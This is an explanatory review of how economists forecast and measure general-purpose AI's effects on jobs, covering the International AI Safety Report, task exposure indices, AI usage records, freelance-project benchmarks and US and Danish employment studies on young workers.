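# Forecasting the labour market effects of general-purpose AI

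## What the International AI Safety Report says about jobs

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysis. Office jobs consist largely of tasks like these, so economists and governments want to know how the technology will affect employment, wages and the gap between high and low earners. Forecasters usually begin by scoring how much of each job AI could do or speed up. They then check the employment figures to date and project forward with economic models or expert surveys, but their forecasts differ widely.

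The countries that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 agreed to support a joint scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies). The experts wrote for policymakers, had full discretion over the text and recommended no policies. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was a senior adviser on this edition and the next.

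Section 2.3.1 of the January 2025 edition covers the labour market and begins with the range of work that general-purpose AI could affect. Earlier machines mostly took over physical work and routine computing, but general-purpose AI extends automation to mathematics, programming and professional writing. By one estimate, it could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, though that figure does not show how pay or employment would change. Automation has tended to raise average wages in the long run without permanently lowering employment. Some researchers think this pattern would break if AI passed a certain level of ability, a claim the report describes as controversial. Economists also disagree about timing. Some think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years, while others do not expect a sudden jump.

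According to Bengio, AI's effect on the labour market depends largely on how quickly AI improves, how widely businesses adopt it, and how demand for human labour changes as productivity rises. Because people need time to change jobs, improvement spread over several decades would probably change wages gradually, whereas a rapid gain in reliability and autonomy could bring sudden wage cuts and forced job changes within a decade. Slow adoption can limit the effects of even very capable AI, since firms have to reorganise around it and it may cost more than the wages it saves. Researchers whom Bengio cites estimated that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could handle. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, tend to speed up adoption because a firm can hand over a whole workflow at once.

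AI could harm workers even if it causes no net job loss, because the new jobs may not go to the people who lost theirs. The International AI Safety Report cites estimates that workers who lose a job involuntarily earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, even once they find new work, and that their risk of death rises by 50% to 100% in the first year after losing the job.

### From tasks to jobs

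AI takes over or speeds up tasks, and a job consists of many tasks. Radiology is the usual example. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts that AI did enter the field, and the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with regulatory clearance. Radiologists are still in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against the patient's history, judge how urgent a case is, explain results and sign the report. But an ageing population has raised demand for scans anyway, which makes the example weaker evidence than it looks. A survey that Bengio cites provides broader, though early, evidence. In it, 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced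 some worker tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

Economists explain how AI's effects on tasks become effects on jobs through displacement, productivity and new tasks. Displacement happens when AI does work that people used to be paid for, which lowers demand for workers with that skill. Productivity has the opposite effect, because when workers get more done in an hour, the product can become cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and economic growth can raise demand for labour in work that AI does not do.

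New tasks can also make up for lost ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. David Autor and three other economists argue in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* that new work pays a premium because it creates demand for scarce expertise. New tasks are the hardest channel to forecast because nobody can list them in advance. Leaving them out of a forecast overstates job losses, but assuming that they will arrive at the old rate means extrapolating from technologies that could do much less than AI.

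### A worked example

Within a single occupation, the balance between displacement and productivity depends heavily on how customers respond to a lower price. The International AI Safety Report makes this point qualitatively, but it can be worked out exactly with some arithmetic.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a factor A. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. The elasticity of demand, written e, is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the amount sold grows by the factor A^e. Each worker now produces A times as much, so the labour needed changes by A^e divided by A, or:

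A^(e−1)

A productivity gain of 25% (A = 1.25) is realistic, since the second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives 15–30% as the range in most real workplace experiments. With this gain, the price falls by 20%, and an occupation that started with 100 workers changes as follows.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Amount sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 12% | 89 |
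| 1 | up 25% | 100 |
| 1.5 | up 40% | 112 |

Employment falls by about 11% when e = 0.5 and rises by about 12% when e = 1.5, from the same tool with the same effect on each worker. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap it gets. A company with a long list of programs that it could never afford to commission may buy far more software once the price drops. If demand does differ in this way, one AI assistant could shrink the first occupation and enlarge the second. (Both cases are illustrations; neither rests on a measured elasticity.)

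The result depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. The formula holds wages fixed, treats the AI tool as free, spreads the productivity gain evenly over all the work, and ignores changes in quality and in customers' incomes. It also assumes that firms pass the full saving on to customers. A firm that keeps its price unchanged needs 20% fewer workers, whatever the elasticity. If wages make up half the cost of the product and other costs stay the same, the same productivity gain lowers the price by only 10%. Employment then falls by about 6% even with an elasticity of 1.5, and would grow only if the elasticity exceeded roughly 2.1. The formula also assumes that every unit of output still takes some human work. Once AI does the whole job alone, extra sales create no extra work in that occupation at any elasticity.

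### Expert tasks and novice tasks

It matters whether AI removes the hard part or the easy part of a job, but the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost some of their basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost more of their skilled work, such as checking stock against records and computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

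Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that workers can do only tasks at or below their own level of expertise, and that each worker in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks. When automation removes the expert tasks, people who were previously unqualified can compete for the job, so pay tends to fall while employment grows. When it removes the novice tasks, workers spend more of their time on difficult work, fewer people qualify, and their scarcity raises pay.

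Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had been removed or added, and judged how expert each task was by how rare and specialised its wording was. Separately from the effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, so the direction of change for any one job is less certain than in the example of the two clerks. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) allow for this uncertainty. In their example of an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks, pay falls or stays flat if those tasks were expert, and employment falls or stays flat if they were inexpert.

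The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which is the low-elasticity case in the table. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming an elasticity above one. The rise in clerks' pay is hard to explain by a fall in demand alone, but pay could have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left.

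Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that a single technology such as AI can raise the barriers to some occupations and lower them in others. Early findings on general-purpose AI fit both patterns. Bengio notes that less experienced workers often gain the most from using it, which could narrow pay gaps within an occupation. But high earners hold more of the jobs that AI could make more productive, which could widen pay gaps between occupations.

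### What changed by 2026

Evidence on employment was thin in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported in October that AI had spread widely in some office work, especially coding, while overall employment and wages had changed little. Researchers had found only narrow exceptions: a possible decline in employment among young workers in AI-intensive roles, and falling employment in translation and in occupations where AI can automate novice tasks. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts a fall in that last group.

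The second full edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of an AI summit in India. Bengio and colleagues dropped several topics, such as privacy and copyright, but kept the labour market. They now cited national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They also cited several studies that found declines since late 2022 for early-career workers in the occupations where AI could do or speed up the most tasks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. These results are compatible because young workers in such occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a real fall in their employment might barely change the national total.

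In 2026, Bengio and colleagues were as uncertain as before about the size and timing of future effects, but they added a deciding factor, which is whether AI's abilities will become broad enough to do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect modest effects and those who expect far lower wages and employment is about this question. The history of earlier machines is least helpful here, because those machines always left people other work to do. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will create new labour-intensive tasks on a large scale.

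The 2026 report's conclusion also concerns weaker AI than firms can now buy. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was citing research in which the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. The absence of an overall employment effect up to 2025 is good evidence about the systems of that period and how firms used them, but much weaker evidence about agents that can work for days.

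Several gaps in the evidence appear in both editions:

- Data on who uses AI at work are scarce, particularly outside the United States. In the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues add that most researchers therefore fall back on exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, as a stand-in for actual use.
- Little is known about the jobs that AI creates. In 2025 Bengio judged the data too poor to guide retraining programmes, and a year later researchers were still studying displacement far more than new work or changing career paths.
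- Nobody has shown which policies protect workers well. Governments often turn to retraining, but evidence for it was limited in the 2025 edition and mixed in the 2026 one.
- The links from AI use to later employment and wages remain hard to trace. Bengio found no comprehensive studies of long-term effects, and Bengio and colleagues still lacked the data to connect use with hiring and pay.

The International AI Safety Report attributes these gaps to how new general-purpose AI is and how difficult it is to separate its effects from everything else that affects an economy. Time will help with the first problem, but separating the effects requires comparing workers who are exposed to AI with workers who are not, so researchers need a way to tell the two groups apart.

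## How researchers measure which jobs AI could affect

Exposure scores sort workers by how much AI could affect their jobs, and researchers can calculate them before any firm has adopted the technology. Records of what people use AI for came later and cover fewer workers.

### Rating jobs task by task

Many later studies rely on the scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team based the scores on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Acute care nurses, for example, set up and monitor ventilators, while online merchants email customers to confirm their orders.

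For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering quality. They chose one of three labels:

- **E0:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** the model alone, used through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- **E2:** the model alone does not halve the time, but would do so with extra software that someone could build around it, including image tools.

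Eloundou and her co-authors rated some of the work themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had experience of reviewing OpenAI's models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated all the tasks separately. The researchers then averaged the ratings within each occupation in three ways. For an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 5 are E1, 8 are E2 and 7 are E0, the scores are:

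| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5 ÷ 20 | 0.25 |
| E1 + 0.5 E2 | (5 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.45 |
| E1 + E2 | (5 + 8) ÷ 20 | 0.65 |

The lowest score describes a case where nobody builds any extra software, and the highest describes one where all of it gets built. The middle score counts E2 tasks as half because the software takes further investment. In most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues also gave the tasks that O\*NET calls core twice the weight of supplementary ones. If the five E1 tasks in the example were supplementary and the other 15 were core, the lowest score would drop from 0.25 to 0.14.

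If the 20 tasks took equal time, a score of 0.25 would mean that AI could save 12.5% of the working day, not a quarter, because it would halve the time spent on five tasks. Each worker could then produce about 14% more. Halving the time spent on all 13 exposed tasks would save 32.5% of the hours and raise output per worker by about 48%. Whether the occupation then grew or shrank would still depend on the elasticity of demand.

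The study's main figures are out of date, since the raters had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. By the middle score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. In the human ratings, that second share ranged from 3% for the language model alone to 49% with every tool that might be built around it.

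People and GPT-4 also disagreed more than the raw figures suggest. On the lowest score, their ratings matched 81% of the time. But each labelled only about 15% of tasks E1, so random labelling at those rates would produce a match about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 for the highest score, so they agreed much more on what AI might do with added software.

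Splitting jobs into tasks causes some of the difficulty. O\*NET puts the work of a casino cashier and an online merchant under the same activity, carrying out financial transactions, although the cashier does it in person. Barbers scored as fairly exposed because the averages took little account of which tasks matter most to the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks leaves out the unwritten skills that make someone competent.

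Exposure was generally higher in better-paid work, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which mainly hit routine jobs. By the middle score, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was zero in the jobs needing the least preparation, 34.5% in the second-highest of the five preparation levels and 26.5% in the highest. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored high, and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored low.

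### Comparing countries

*Gen-AI*, a January 2024 staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and almost 40% worldwide.

The IMF's researchers used a measure that compares what AI applications do, such as recognising images or generating text, with the human abilities each occupation requires, rather than rating tasks. The IMF's slides on this research, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, describe exposure as the degree of overlap between the two. The researchers ranked occupations by this overlap, called those above the median highly exposed, and counted the people who work in them. Rich countries have more office and professional jobs, so more of their workers are in highly exposed occupations.

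The 60% therefore reflects the mix of jobs in rich countries more than how capable AI is. Half of all occupations are above the median by definition, and that would still be true if AI became twice as good at everything.

A second index separates exposed jobs that AI may help from those it may replace. Tavares, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2023) built it from O\*NET data on working conditions and skills, including how much a job depends on face-to-face communication, how much responsibility it carries and how serious a mistake would be. Judges and surgeons score high on both indices because AI overlaps with much of what they do, but people are likely to want a human in charge. Telemarketers are highly exposed but score low on the second index. The IMF put roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies in the group that AI may replace.

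The index relies on a judgement about society as well as technology, because it assumes that courts and hospitals will keep requiring human decisions. It cannot show how many judges or surgeons they will need once each one works faster. Using data on workers in two advanced and four emerging economies, Tavares and colleagues found that women and highly educated workers were more exposed in both the protected and unprotected groups of jobs, and that high earners were more likely to be in the protected group.

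The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, updated its own index in May 2025 in *Generative AI and jobs*. Its researchers went back to rating tasks, but this time they surveyed workers. They collected 52,558 ratings from 1,640 workers in Poland of how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks. International experts then discussed the ratings over several rounds, and the researchers used the results to score occupations worldwide. Surveying workers deals with one weakness of the 2023 American ratings, whose raters mostly judged jobs they had never done. But workers may know little about what the newest AI can do, or may not want to call their own work replaceable.

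About 25% of workers worldwide have jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed of the index's four levels, according to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025). The share of employment with some exposure ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income countries. Clerical jobs are the most exposed, and women are more exposed than men because they hold more of these jobs. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* reports that the most exposed level accounts for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's in high-income countries. The ILO expects most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear because they include tasks that still need a person.

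The ILO's 25% and the IMF's 40% are both estimates of global exposure, but they don't conflict because they measure different things. The ILO's figure is based on how far AI could automate particular tasks, and the IMF's on a ranking of occupations by the abilities they need. Eloundou's 80% is higher still because it includes every American worker with at least a tenth of their job exposed. None of these figures measures the share of jobs at risk, so it would be a mistake to use them that way in a forecast.

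### What people use AI for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the Anthropic Economic Index since 2025. An automated classifier matches samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorts them by how the person works with the model. Use counts as automation when the person hands the task over to Claude, and as complementary when the person works through the task with Claude, learns from Claude or asks it to check a draft.

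The share of use that counts as automation depends heavily on who is using the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business traffic through its API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software, was automation. The share on the Claude.ai website was about 50%. A firm that writes a program to call Claude thousands of times has usually already decided that nobody needs to take part in each exchange.

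Complementary use then rose slightly in both channels, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), which covers a week in February. Better models had not pushed people towards handing over more of their work, at least by then. (The sample came before the strongest agents of late 2026.)

These figures come from one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for coding, and they leave out people who use only a rival's product or no AI. They also don't show what happens after the conversation. If an analyst asks Claude for a finished report and then spends the afternoon rewriting it, the conversation still counts as automation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) adds a survey of users, begun in April, on how AI is changing their work. The survey helps show what happens after the conversation, but it still reaches only Claude users.

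Broader surveys measure how far adoption has spread, but their results depend on who is counted. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Use at work is lower. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic cited surveys in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, while 9.7% of US firms used it to produce goods or services, up from 3.7%. Many employees use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. The survey of firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank, so it understates the share of workers whose employers have adopted AI.

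### Why an exposed job may not change

None of the exposure scores include the cost of automation. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and four colleagues (2024) worked out whether replacing people with a computer vision system would save enough in wages to pay for the system. They found that it would for tasks accounting for 23% of the wages US employers pay for visual tasks, the figure given in the International AI Safety Report. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

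That result does not apply directly to general-purpose AI. Much of the expense came from building and training a vision system for one job, whereas a firm can rent a general-purpose model and use it for many jobs. The firm must still connect the model to its own records, check the output and pay for mistakes.

A task can count as exposed even if the AI often gets it wrong. In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated exposure by weighting each task by its importance in the job and by how often Claude succeeded at it. Some occupations, including data entry keyers and database architects, still scored high, but the ranking changed. Claude also succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

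Old ratings understate AI's abilities because they miss what newer models can do. The low scores for science are a clear example. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November models solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. The 2023 ratings are out of date as measures of how much work AI can do now, but they may still rank occupations in roughly the right order, which is all a researcher needs to compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones.

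### Testing AI on whole projects

Researchers can test AI on complete pieces of paid work instead of guessing from a task description what it can do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to do this. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and were worth over $140,000, or about $580 each.

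An AI agent receives a client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional produced, and the agent passes if a client would accept its version as at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

Scores on the test introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) have risen very quickly. When the test was introduced in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Scale Labs' public ranking with 21.25%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on its release on 9 November 2026, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

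Some of the early rise came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. Firms can use the same set-up, so the gain is real, but not all of it came from better models. The pace also cannot last, because a score of 41.3% can double only once without exceeding 100%.

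The results also allow a rough estimate of cost. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If the agent had spent the full amount each time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because more than five in six attempts failed. The average project was worth only $580. With the same spending and a pass rate of 41.3%, the cost falls to about $360. A higher pass rate can therefore turn automation from a loss into a saving, even if the AI gets no cheaper.

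Neither figure accounts for the work of checking which results are good enough, which takes skill. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when the true rate was 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished.

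Agents' pass rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, unlike in Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow in other office work as it has in software.

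Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on such tasks don't mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, find the relevant files and remember what colleagues agreed last month.

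Epoch AI, a research group, tested this on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but the tasks are closer to a salaried job than freelance commissions are. An AI that does two-thirds of an assignment well can save an employee a lot of time, but the employer still needs someone who can identify the mistakes and do the rest.

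## What employment data show up to 2026

More than three years of employment data have accumulated since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have found no clear effect of AI on total employment. But among workers in their early twenties, employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

### Whole economies

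The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the occupational mix, or the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing office clerks on a large scale, their share of the workforce would shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

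Mass displacement would show up in the occupational mix, but smaller effects can easily go unnoticed. For example, if firms stop hiring junior accountants but keep their senior ones, accountants' share of the workforce may barely change for several years.

Denmark has more detailed evidence, because its national statistics office can link survey answers to each worker's pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded to the second. They then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who used AI chatbots and similar workers who did not.

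Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study found average effects on earnings and hours that were close to zero, and it ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result also held for daily users, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had also found effects close to zero and ruled out any larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025).

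Chatbots changed how people worked. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

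Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that chatbots had replaced junior staff by December 2024, when the pay records end. The records don't cover the effects of agents that work for hours on their own, which firms could not yet buy. A comparison between firms also cannot detect an effect that reaches all of them, such as customers using AI for work they used to buy from either kind of firm.

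Freelancers felt the effects sooner than salaried workers. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, review research on online freelance markets and report that generative AI has generally reduced demand or earnings for easily automated work such as writing and translation. A client who no longer needs a translator can stop placing orders, whereas an employer has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave. Falling demand for freelance work may therefore be an early sign of falling demand for salaried workers, but only in jobs that consist mostly of similar self-contained tasks.

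Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rate the exposure to AI of tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score miss these changes to tasks.

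### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll provider for US employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors and divided them into five groups, or exposure quintiles.

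Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Among 22–25-year-olds, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also risen by 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

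Only about half of the 19% is therefore a fall in employment. The rest is growth that did not happen, assuming exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the others. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles. By June 2026 that group had shrunk to about 51, while the other 43 had grown to 47, for a total of 98. Young people were finding work in less exposed occupations, but not quite enough to make up for the decline in the exposed ones.

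The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a 6% fall in their employment lowers the total by less than 0.6%.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, measured the same way. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

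The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Departures became rarer in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed. This pattern fits firms leaving junior posts unfilled better than it fits firms dismissing junior staff and giving their work to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, but not in the same way where they mainly work through tasks with it. Among workers over 40, this collaborative use was associated with faster employment growth. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it. But these occupations may also differ in other ways, such as how much routine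 work they give to beginners.

It is less clear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the ADP data grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only about 2 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, their gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points, so the fall in young people's employment there looks solid. For the United States as a whole, however, 19% is probably too high.

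In the ADP data, young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's. Among workers of all ages in the most exposed US occupations, men's employment grew faster than women's (Smith 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*). Workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of that difference.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's release

Many studies treat November 2022 as the date when AI began to affect employment. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that using this date leads researchers to blame AI for a decline that had already started.

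One study used monthly US records of unemployment benefit claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits. This risk is usually much lower in groups exposed to AI than in, say, construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the risk in the most exposed groups levelled off after the release instead of climbing faster.

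The timing matches a rise in interest rates. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, that effect was no longer statistically significant. They also point to overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and to a 2022 tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ in the short run.

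Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Their results hardly change when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed one and adjusted for features of the occupations.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
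|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 percentage points |
| Suitability for working from home | 15 percentage points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 percentage points |
| All three | 8 percentage points |

The interest-rate adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Those responses came mostly through industries that produce goods, so the adjustment may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

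Of the three adjustments, the one for education changes the estimate most, halving it and leaving it only weakly significant. With all three, the estimate could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

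They also concede that their data contain pre-trends, differences between the groups that were already developing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when their workers could work from home. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by late 2022, could be a return to normal, but the other 17 need a different explanation.

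The date of ChatGPT's release cannot settle whether AI has reduced employment. Models improved gradually before and after it, and firms may hire according to what they expect AI to do next year. An effect that grew with the technology would produce a slowly widening gap, so the lack of a sudden break in November 2022 is only weak evidence against an AI effect. But a decline that began early in 2022, when few firms had any such tool, must have started for other reasons. Both sets of findings would fit a slump that had ordinary causes and that AI later prolonged.

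### Workers who were never hired

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. To claim unemployment benefits in the United States, people generally must have lost a job. A new graduate who cannot find work may not qualify, and so would not appear in the claims data. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, employment among young people falls while benefit claims stay flat, which is close to what the payroll and claims records show.

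Frank and his co-authors recognised this gap and also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 started fewer jobs in highly exposed occupations than earlier graduates did, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a wider problem than AI. This evidence conflicts with an explanation based only on AI, but the profiles record job starts only up to December 2024 and miss the later widening of the gap in the payroll data.

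Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 US unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not leaving their jobs faster, which supports the idea that hiring is the problem.

The effect is not large enough to show up among graduates as a whole. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI use was more widespread than ever. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points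 but did not change the result.

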